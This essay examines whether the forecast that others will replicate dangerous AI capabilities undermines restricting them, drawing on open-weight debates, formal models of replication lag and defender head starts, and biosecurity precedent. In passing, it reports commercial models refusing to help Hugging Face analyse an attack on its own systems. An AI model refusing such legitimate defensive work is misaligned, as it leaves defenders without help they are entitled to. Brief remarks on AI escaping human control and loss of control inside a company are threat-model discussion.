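# Does the inevitability of replication undermine restricting dangerous AI capabilities?

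## The argument and what would test it

Some AI models can find and exploit flaws in software, and some researchers and developers fear that other models will help people misuse biology. To restrict such capabilities, a developer can keep a model to itself or sell it only to vetted customers. A government can bar exports of the model or the chips used to train it, and a research funder can decline to pay for the work. A common objection to these restrictions is that someone else will build the same thing anyway.

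Written out, the objection has four steps:

1. If one party holds back a dangerous capability, another party will replicate it, whether by its own development, by copying, by theft or through a leak.
2. Restricting the capability therefore does not change the outcome.
3. Restriction has costs. Users lose benefits, for example, and whoever keeps access gains power over everyone else.
4. So nobody should impose it.

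The first step is a forecast, and it may well be true. The second step follows only if the outcome doesn't depend on when the other party succeeds, who that party is, or what defenders have done in the meantime. Even if the second step fails, one could still argue more modestly that restriction may change the outcome only a little and have large downsides. But that argument needs an estimate of how much restriction achieves, and the forecast that others will succeed anyway doesn't provide one.

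### Open-weight and closed models

Much of the present dispute is about who holds the weights of language models. The weights, also called parameters, are the very large set of numbers that make up a model, and its developer sets them by training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model through a service, so it can log what they ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

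The difference matters most when someone has made a mistake, because a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to publish its weights. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, as The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* recounts. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model worldwide. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that argues against restricting such models, concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them.

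### Three claims that travel together

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, gives a current version of the objection in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He argues that open-weight models have come close enough to the best closed ones that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". The debate in the title concerned Anthropic's Mythos models, the first of which, Claude Mythos Preview, went to selected defenders before anyone else. Uren says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put more effort into securing public and private systems than into guardrails and export bans.

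This argument claims that restriction is futile. Yet the remedy Uren proposes takes time, and he expects it to be "a heavy lift". If governments and companies have years of security work ahead of them, it matters to them whether the desktop Mythos arrives this winter or the winter after.

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made an older and more elaborate case. Howard, a founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, was answering proposals to license the development of the most powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a regulator who wants a guarantee must limit the public to a narrow service and leave the full model with a few companies. Those companies would then hold far more power than anyone else, and everyone who cares about power would try to get the same capabilities. They could steal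 the weights, which are just numbers and cost almost nothing to copy, or train their own model for about $100 million, which any large company and most governments could afford. Limits on computing power would also fail, in his view, because volunteers could train models jointly over the internet. He called the whole attempt at control "pointless and ineffective".

Part of Howard's argument is out of date. The essayist Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, puts the cost of advancing the frontier slightly at hundreds of billions of dollars, which rules out nearly everyone on Howard's list of buyers. But copying, the cheap route in Howard's argument, costs no more than it did.

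Howard's essay also contains a claim that goes well beyond futility. If only those rich enough to train a model or unscrupulous enough to steal one end up with full access, then restriction has favoured worse actors. A reader of the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *The second system problem*, put this more bluntly in a comment: restrictions fall mainly on ethical builders, because the unethical ones evade them. (The post itself starts from the same forecast of replication and draws nearly the opposite lesson. If one careful team builds a safe system and a sloppy neighbour can still build an unsafe one, somebody has to stop the neighbour.)

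The industry letter makes a third claim, that attackers will use advanced AI and restriction deprives defenders of the comparably strong models they need to detect and respond to them. Security specialists made a similar argument in June about the order against Anthropic. Their open letter, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

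People often make these three claims together, but they are hard to reconcile. If restriction changed nothing, it could not favour or deprive anybody. The second and third claims depend on restriction working, but on the wrong people. In the June episode, Anthropic protested that the capability behind the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, defenders could have switched to those models and lost little. If instead Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were better than anything else on offer, the order took something from attackers too. Restriction can be both futile against attackers and harmful to defenders only if attackers have another source of the same capability that defenders can't or won't use. They may have one, since security firms follow procurement rules and terms of service and criminals do not, but this has to be checked for the particular people and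 products involved.

The letter's central assumption, that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, also needs checking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed it in a statement that Anthropic published in late July 2026. He opposed a ban on open-weight models, but thought broad access at least as likely to help attackers more. He feared that a capable model might let someone prepare a biological attack quickly, while defence takes years even when it goes well. Both sides have money at stake, because the signatories include companies that publish open-weight models or sell the chips to run them, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

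### What "eventually" leaves open

Uren gives release dates that are a good test of whether "restriction changes nothing" follows from "someone will build it". Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in mid-December, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 followed in late January 2026. An independent evaluation found Kimi competitive with the other two on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

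Suppose those structured tasks had been the dangerous capability, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both withheld their models but Kimi had still appeared on the same day. "Someone will build it anyway" would have come true in about two months, but restriction would still have changed the outcome. No outsider could have used the capability from November to January. Anthropic and OpenAI could have spent those weeks giving selected defenders private access (defender-first release), so that systems had fewer open flaws when Kimi appeared. A different developer would also have built the first public version. That version would have been a file that nobody can recall, which is worse than a service that its owner can monitor, so restriction can do harm as well as good.

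The interval in this example is the replication lag, the time between the first appearance of a capability and its possession by some other given party. The defensive window is the part of the lag in which defenders can put protection in place. It is usually shorter than the full lag because defenders have to learn of the danger and get access before they can act. Borretti similarly proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, since almost anything becomes inevitable over a long enough future and that has no implications for what to do now. A capability that is 10-inevitable calls for quite different policies from one that is 0.2-inevitable.

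One can accept the forecast of replication and still reject the conclusion that it undermines restrictions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others "will do so nearly as fast", and that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is untenable. In the same passage, he calls for chip export controls to hold back authoritarian states for a few years and give democracies time to build more carefully. The controls might not achieve that delay, but they are consistent with his forecast because they aim to affect who gets powerful AI first.

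Two months is an unreliable estimate of the lag even in this one case. Release dates show when the public got a model, which is later than when its developer had it, and Kimi matched only part of what the American models could do. Developers can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, a practice called distillation. In his July statement, Amodei credited distillation with bringing Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The White House has accused Kimi's maker, Moonshot, of building a later model, Kimi K3, in this way from Anthropic's Fable. To the extent that replication relies on distillation, it requires the original to be on sale. A lag measured while customers can query the original may therefore be shorter than it would be if the developer had kept the model back, and the forecast in step 1 is partly a forecast about what happens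 without restriction.

### How inevitable is replication?

The strongest statement of step 1 is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to speed up the automation of work. They argue that humanity discovers technologies in roughly a fixed order, as soon as the prerequisites exist. They cite simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886 on different continents, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. They also cite failed bans, such as Britain's prohibition on exporting industrial machinery and the American attempt to control strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

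These cases support a forecast that someone will develop the technology. They are much weaker evidence that restriction is pointless, and Barnett and colleagues do not quite claim that it is. They accept that barriers may delay a technology and deny only that barriers can prevent it. A five-year delay would matter a great deal in present-day AI. The Hall and Héroult case shows how short the lag can be when nobody is restricting a technology, but the dispute is about what happens when someone is.

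In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher on the future of AI, suspects, perhaps unfairly by her own account, that people treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited, so that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". As evidence, she lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Human cloning has barely progressed anywhere, even without an explicit agreement among states. Economic incentives can be weak even where nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

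Barnett and colleagues have a fair answer to some of this. They say societies can easily forgo nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They give nuclear weapons as an example of the hard cases, where a technology's payoff is large, quick and irreplaceable.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has gone further than Grace in collecting cases. He introduced the project in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog. His catalogue of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built grew to about 160 candidates, though he said many still needed a lot of analysis. It includes nuclear weapons as a case of restraint, because most of the thirty or so programmes that governments considered or began ended without a bomb.

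The catalogue has a selection bias because Maas looked for cases of restraint. It cannot yield a success rate without a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop. It is also hard to tell whether people restrained a technology or it was not good enough. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, which the essay attributes to local taste, but poor batteries would explain it just as well. Another bias makes restraint look rarer than it is, because abandoned projects are easier to forget than weapons that exist. In *No True Scotland*, written as criticalmaas, Maas warns against dismissing inconvenient cases one after another until no evidence could count against inevitability.

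The catalogue shows that valuable, seemingly inevitable technologies have sometimes been delayed for decades. It doesn't give a probability that any particular AI capability will be delayed, and Maas himself notes that AI lacks several features that helped delay earlier technologies. Earlier projects often had a single institutional owner or were a long way from profitable use, and neither is true of AI.

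### Why biology is the usual comparison

Life scientists have faced the same objection for decades, over particular papers and grants. Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the fiercest disputes have been over experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. In the United States, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on such work.

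Biology resembles AI more closely than nuclear weapons do in a few relevant ways. Much of the research is civilian, international and published, and many laboratories could repeat a result. Defenders want the same findings as attackers, because people who make vaccines or watch for outbreaks need to know what a pathogen might become. The committees that decided these cases also left written reasons that show how they dealt with the claim that someone else would do the work anyway.

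The comparison with biology fails in two places. First, anyone who obtains a stolen or published set of weights can use the model as well as its developer can, given computers to run it, so the lag can fall from years to an afternoon. Second, the reader of a biology paper still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill that takes long practice to acquire. Publishing a paper therefore leaves a further delay between knowing a result and being able to use it, which publishing a model's weights mostly removes. A dangerous-looking paper that led to no visible harm is weak evidence that releasing a dangerous model would be harmless.

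This both weakens and supports the objection. Building a frontier model from nothing is slow and very expensive, so a well-guarded closed model may keep its lead for some time, but a leak could end that lead at once. The two fields also overlap. If an AI model can supply some of the expertise an attacker lacks, it weakens the barrier that made open publication in biology tolerable.

### Three questions for the evidence

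An estimate of how long the lag lasts has to specify who is catching up, since a rival laboratory, a hostile state and a lone criminal will reach the same capability at different times. It should also distinguish the lag when the original is on sale from the lag when it is withheld.

The value of a delay before replication depends partly on what defenders do with it. Two months is plenty for a company that can fix its software in a week, but almost nothing against a threat that calls for a new vaccine. If defenders do nothing during a long delay, its only benefit is preventing attacks while it lasts.

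The results of formal models of delay depend on whom restriction slows, as does the strength of the claims about worse actors and deprived defenders. Restricted work or demand may move to other people, places or products, which is called displacement, and the people who take it up may be less careful than those who obeyed. If restriction mostly slows careful people, a long lag makes matters worse.

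## Models of who a restriction delays

People used "someone else will do it" to excuse taking a bad job long before anyone applied it to AI models. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003) opens with a scientist who takes a job working on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would be better off without the research but points out, correctly, that another scientist would do it instead. Glover thinks this argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. It is also hard to accept, because somebody will always apply to be a hired killer or a police torturer, and the argument would excuse taking those jobs too.

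Glover rejects one popular answer, "What if everyone did that?" An accurate description of the scientist's choice has to mention the equally qualified replacement. With that included, asking what would happen if everyone in that position took the job gives the same answer as asking about one scientist. Glover instead counts the side effects of refusing. The scientist can look for useful research and can campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. A refusal on principle may also slightly lower the standing of such work among colleagues. But Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have few benefits of refusing to weigh against the salary.

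In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) defines the difference a person makes by taking a job as the value of what they do minus the value of what their replacement would have done. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and their replacement would have saved nine, the doctor makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, an engineer who joins a petrochemical company makes other people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide than it would have with someone else in the job.

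A developer's decision to release a dangerous capability makes no difference only if a replacement would do the same thing at the same time. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses "pre-emption" for cases where, if one person holds back, another will do something similar with equivalent consequences. If another chemist is certain to take a weapons job, for example, refusing it does not even make the weapons less likely. But Venkatesh also remarks that slowing the pace of carbon emissions may reduce harm, even if pre-emption cancels much of the effect on the total. The same is true of AI. If a developer publishes a dangerous model eight months before a rival would have, no one else would have made such a model available during those eight months.

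Releasing a dangerous capability earlier can increase the total harm or only make it happen sooner, depending on what ends the harm. Suppose attackers do a fixed amount of damage each month from the release until defences are ready. If defenders are already at work and will finish on a certain date, releasing eight months early adds eight months of damage. If defenders start work only after the release and then need a year, an early release makes the year of damage start sooner but doesn't lengthen it. Delay therefore prevents far more harm when defenders use the time to prepare, though it still helps victims when they don't, since a person killed in September rather than January gains eight months of life.

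Glover also addresses people who each contribute only a little to a harm. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, so none makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it. Replication lag also comes in degrees. If a published training method and a leaked dataset each shorten a rival's work by three weeks, neither the publisher nor the leaker can claim to have made no difference.

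Some people refuse to do harmful work whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes an AI version in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, in which a company might drop out of the race because it finds destroying humanity unacceptable even if someone else will do it anyway. Glover suspects people who follow the principle of caring too much about their own innocence when others will suffer for it. The principle is also a poor basis for public policy, because a government has to protect its citizens from an attack no matter who made it possible.

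### Ten groups with a 10% chance each

These arguments assume that a replacement will turn up. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is so likely, even if everyone means well. Suppose that ten groups could each release a dangerous capability, that releasing it would do more harm than good, and that each group independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this and releasing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. For N groups that each have a chance p of releasing it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

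This can happen even if no group is reckless or biased. In the model, each group's estimate of the value of release is the true value plus a random error, equally likely to be positive or negative. But the most optimistic group decides the outcome, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. If the true value is one unit below zero and a typical error is also one unit, a single group would release by mistake about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one does is about half.

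This is a good argument that someone will replicate a withheld capability, because each additional group that could release it brings the chance closer to certainty. It is an equally good argument that the release will be a mistake. Typically, nine of the ten groups correctly judge that nobody should release the capability, but the tenth releases it. The remedy is to take the decision away from individual groups. If the ten agreed to follow a majority vote and still erred independently at the same rate, they would vote for a mistaken release in fewer than one case in 5,000.

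If one of the ten groups decides on its own not to release, the chance that at least one group will release falls only from 65% to 61%. A rule that halved every group's chance of releasing would lower the overall chance to 40%.

The basic model contains no dates, but they are easy to add. If each group has a 10% chance of release every year, the first release comes after an average of about 1.5 years with ten groups and about 2.4 years with five. Halving the number of capable groups delays the first release by about 11 months but doesn't prevent it.

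The 65% figure assumes that the errors are independent. Ten laboratories that read the same evaluations and hire from the same few universities will often make the same mistake, and if they always did, the chance would fall back to 10%. The model also leaves out self-interest. Competition raises the chance of a release because a company that expects to profit from one has reasons to go ahead besides an honest misjudgement.

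Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by sharing information, discounting their own optimism, or deferring to a vote or an institution. They give the example of American microbiologists, who in 1974 agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. National laws are less reliable, because the most optimistic country can still allow what others ban, just as the most optimistic scientist could act alone. The curse works in reverse if every government must approve a release, because the most pessimistic one then decides, and some good releases never happen.

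Predicting that others will develop a dangerous capability can also help to bring it about. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, but at first he resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

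Carlsmith gives a more general version of the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a country believes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if it rushes to build superintelligent AI first and 60% if its rival does, but only 10% if neither rushes. It has a reason to rush if it expects the rival to rush, but a strong reason to hold back if it expects the rival to hold back, because rushing would then raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. People who treat AI as a prisoner's dilemma may conclude that agreement is hopeless when it only requires each side to be confident that the other will hold back. Carlsmith adds that a player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush even with that confidence.

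### Who finds a substitute first

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who would have obtained a capability without a release, and how soon. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, every release is equally bad. Commey's model starts with a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI model. The laboratory can keep the AI model behind a controlled service, give selected defenders early access and publish later, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with very few restrictions.

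Three groups matter in judging who a restriction delays. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary. Defenders, the many maintainers and organisations that protect software and systems, often have little money and none of these ways to get a model. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model that was free and easy to get, but would not go to much trouble to find one.

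If the laboratory restricts its model, adversaries and defenders each look for an adequate substitute, and each finds one after a random wait. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one in the next month does not depend on how long the search has lasted. A single yearly rate therefore describes each group, s for adversaries and d for defenders, and the average wait in years is one divided by that rate. In Commey's baseline, s = 0.95 and d = 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. If a group has several possible routes to a substitute, its rate is the sum of the rates for each route, so every new route, such as a foreign open-weight release, shortens the average wait.

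Restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when s is greater than d. At the baseline rates, an adversary has a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the model immediately would raise both to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. So the complaint that restriction deprives defenders more than attackers can be right, but only if defenders are slower. If they are faster, for example with s = 0.2 and d = 1.5, publication adds 82 points for the adversary and only 22 for the defender.

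Damage also depends on how useful the model is to those who gain access. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. Publication then adds slightly more useful capability for adversaries than for defenders.

#### When publication beats control

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less a restriction keeps from them, and the better publication looks compared with control. Commey calculates how quickly adversaries must find substitutes for publication to be the better choice, using a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability.

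Imagine first that adversaries could never find a substitute. Control would then usually beat publication by some margin. Call this margin θ, measured as a fraction of all the harm that adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. Publication becomes the better policy once the adversaries' rate s passes a threshold:

s* = r × θ / (1 − θ)

Here r is the discount rate, which sets how much less future harm counts than present harm. At the baseline of r = 0.35, harm a year from now counts about 70% as much as harm today. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, and publication is better whenever adversaries would need less than about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, the threshold is 3.15, and publication is better only if they would need less than about four months on average.

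A forecast that adversaries will have a substitute in about a year favours publication if θ is 0.5 and control if θ is 0.9. People who argue only about how soon adversaries will catch up therefore leave out most of what decides the matter. Misuse by opportunists raises θ, as does the inability to withdraw published weights. Benefits to ordinary users lower it, as does defensive work by people who would otherwise have no access. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however quickly adversaries catch up, and if θ is zero or less, publication is better even if adversaries have no other source.

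The same reasoning applies to a state that already has an equivalent model. Restriction doesn't reduce what that state can do, but it may still reduce what defenders can do. Commey concludes that restriction is then justified only if the misuse by others and the permanent losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

#### Attackers with nowhere else to go

Opportunistic attackers have a substitution rate near zero while the model is restricted, so publication gives them nearly the whole capability. A small-time fraudster gains nothing when a foreign intelligence service builds the same model, because the service will not share it. The argument that someone will build the model anyway is therefore weak when applied to these attackers, unless the other developer also publishes it.

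Commey's model overstates how long restriction protects against misuse by opportunists. In its baseline, their misuse under controlled access stays permanently at 4% of its level under minimally restricted publication. But the protection lasts only until someone publishes an equivalent model that opportunists can use, which may well happen. A rival's open-weight release could end it overnight, or might take longer to do so if the model is hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its open-weight Kimi K3, which is more than an opportunist is likely to have.

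Commey compared all four policies by running a fuller version of the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. Continued control was best in 25.3% of the combinations in the slowest quarter for adversary speed and 12.9% of those in the fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more, with control best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter for misuse and 38.2% of those in the highest.

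These percentages are shares of the parameter combinations tested, not probabilities. Every parameter is illustrative, and the results depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Control came out ahead in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The model can show which quantities an argument for or against release depends on, but it can't estimate their values.

### Whether defenders can use the delay

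A defender-first release gives defenders a head start only if they have protection working before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this:

P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

Defenders deploy protection at rate m, adversaries find a substitute at rate s, and the exclusive period lasts t years. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if they had unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the period ends.

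In a fast case, m is 2.5 and s is 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and adversaries about a year. With a one-year period, the fraction is 0.72 and the part in brackets is 0.97, so the chance of success is about 0.70. In a slow case, m is 0.5 and s is 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, and the chance of success is about 0.11.

| Case | m | s | t (years) | P |
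|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast defenders | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Fast defenders, half the time | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Slow defenders | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Slow defenders, unlimited time | 0.5 | 4 | no limit | 0.11 |
| Slow defenders, deploying twice as fast | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |

Fast defenders get most of the benefit of exclusive access in the first six months. Slow defenders gain almost nothing from a longer period, because adversaries have usually found a substitute long before it ends. Slow defenders would nearly double their chances by deploying twice as fast. The length of an exclusive access period, such as a year, is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it will provide.

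These rates are illustrative too. Measured lags between closed and open-weight models do not give s, because a model's release date is not the date on which a particular adversary could use it. Nobody has good figures for m either, and it can fall for unexpected reasons, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own systems in July 2026. The formula also describes a single representative defender. A 70% chance that one electricity company has patched its systems does not protect the customers of another company that never received the model. Giving more companies access would cover more customers, but the AI model could then leak from more places, and Commey's model does not include leaks by recipients.

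#### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security has a similar timing problem. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the vendor needs time to write a patch, but attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a public body that chooses how long to wait before disclosing the flaw. The waiting period protects the vendor while it works, but also sets a deadline, which affects how quickly the vendor produces a patch and how good it is.

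Commey's formula omits this effect, because it keeps m the same however long the exclusive period lasts. If defenders relax when they have more time, a longer delay can lower the chance of success. In the fast case, a six-month period gives a 0.60 chance. If extending the period to a year made defenders work half as fast, m would fall to 1.25 and the chance of success would drop to about 0.51. An indefinite restriction sets no deadline, so whoever imposes it needs some other way to keep defenders working.

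Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against borrowing too much from computer security. Whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would have made the same discovery independently. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence. They argue that AI researchers had applied this conclusion to their own field, where it may not hold. A program usually has a vendor who can fix its flaws, but no vendor can patch people's willingness to believe a convincing fake voice. If there is no defence to deploy, m is zero, and so is the chance of a head start.

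#### Buying time for adaptation

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that others will replicate dangerous AI capabilities but doesn't conclude that restricting them is useless. Her argument relies on two trends. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly. She writes that something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

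A policy can target either the frontier or a fixed capability. The frontier is whichever models are the most advanced at the time, and these will keep needing enormous numbers of chips, which governments can track. A fixed capability is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, and more people can reach it every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, so she thinks trying to prevent it indefinitely by restricting access would be invasive and ineffective.

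But Toner thinks this argument is incomplete, because the dangerous capability would still be on its way. She calls the time between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available an adaptation buffer, and wants governments to use it to make society harder to hurt. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases for months or years, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Commey's formula measures time from when selected defenders receive the model, but much of the work on Toner's list, such as stockpiling protective equipment or helping infrastructure companies rework their security, can start sooner and requires no AI.

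Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), using GPT-3 as an example of falling costs. The computing to train OpenAI's model cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model's performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a rule against everything above a fixed level of capability would apply to ever smaller organisations and eventually, perhaps, individuals. Bernardi and colleagues recommend measures that reduce the harm from a given capability once people have it. For instance, a company will lose less after a phishing email if very few of its staff can open its most sensitive files.

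Falling costs also undermine the assumption that adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate. If the rate starts low and rises every year, the first months of a restriction are safer than the average rate implies, and the later months are more dangerous. Defenders would then do best to start immediately, even if the average date of replication looks distant.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, and she is pessimistic if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive at once. She also limits the argument to misuse. She thinks export controls on chips make more sense as a way to reduce how many organisations can train frontier models, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

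### Danger per month and danger per step

The models above are about access to a capability that already exists. Slowing the development of stronger models is a different kind of delay, and its effect depends on where the danger comes from. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hazard from losing control over AI. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained in training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

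A pause in development stops the step hazard, because no stronger model is in training, but the state hazard from current models continues every month. So a pause helps only if people learn enough during it to make the current models, the next step, or both less dangerous.

Suppose that running today's models carries a 1% risk of disaster each month and training the next model carries a 6% risk. This example counts only the risk up to the end of that training. A developer could start training immediately and accept the 6% risk, or first spend six months on safety research that gradually halves both risks. Training would then carry a 3% risk, but the six months of waiting would add about 4.5%, for a total of 7.5%, so the pause would increase the risk. If running today's models carried only a 0.2% risk each month, the wait would add about 0.9%, for a total of 3.9%, and the pause would reduce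 the risk substantially.

In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Without such learning, neither competing companies nor a coordinated industry would have any reason to slow down.

If a developer withholds a finished model, outsiders cannot misuse it. But any danger from the developer's own use of the model remains, as does the danger from whatever it trains next. A restriction on release can therefore protect well against criminals without preventing a loss of control inside the company.

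Gan also compares companies that race with companies that follow a common rule. In the illustrative baseline, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Both figures are judgements taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A rule that set the same research effort for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way and the industry gets much less of the benefit, so, as with the ten groups, the effect of one party's restraint is a poor guide to what restraint by all of them would achieve.

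In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, which suggests a benefit to openness over secrecy. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, which gives them a reason to race again. The model also excludes criminals and foreign rivals, who could read what the companies publish.

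## How biosecurity advisers decided what to publish

Criminals and hostile states can read a published result as easily as colleagues can. American biologists began to argue seriously about this risk after October 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to several public figures and five people died. The government then spent billions of dollars preparing for bioterrorism, much of it on research into dangerous pathogens, so results that someone might misuse were likely to become more common. Over the next decade, the government's advisers often heard the argument that others could do the work anyway, and sometimes made it themselves, but they drew quite different conclusions from it.

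### Rules for the whole of biology

Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the committee that wrote *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) for the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The committee almost entirely accepted the forecast that others would replicate dangerous research. It thought it "futile to imagine" that anyone could physically restrict access to dangerous pathogens as states restrict access to bomb-grade uranium, because the equipment, skills and information were already available around the world. It also thought that rules binding only Americans would give little protection.

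According to the 2004 report's summary, the committee still wanted scientists to review seven classes of experiment before anyone carried them out or, failing that, before anyone published them in full. These include making a vaccine ineffective and making a pathogen more transmissible. Safety committees at some 400 institutions would review proposals first and pass the hard cases to a national body, while journals would screen papers voluntarily. Because scientists abroad could do the same work, the committee urged other countries to adopt the system too.

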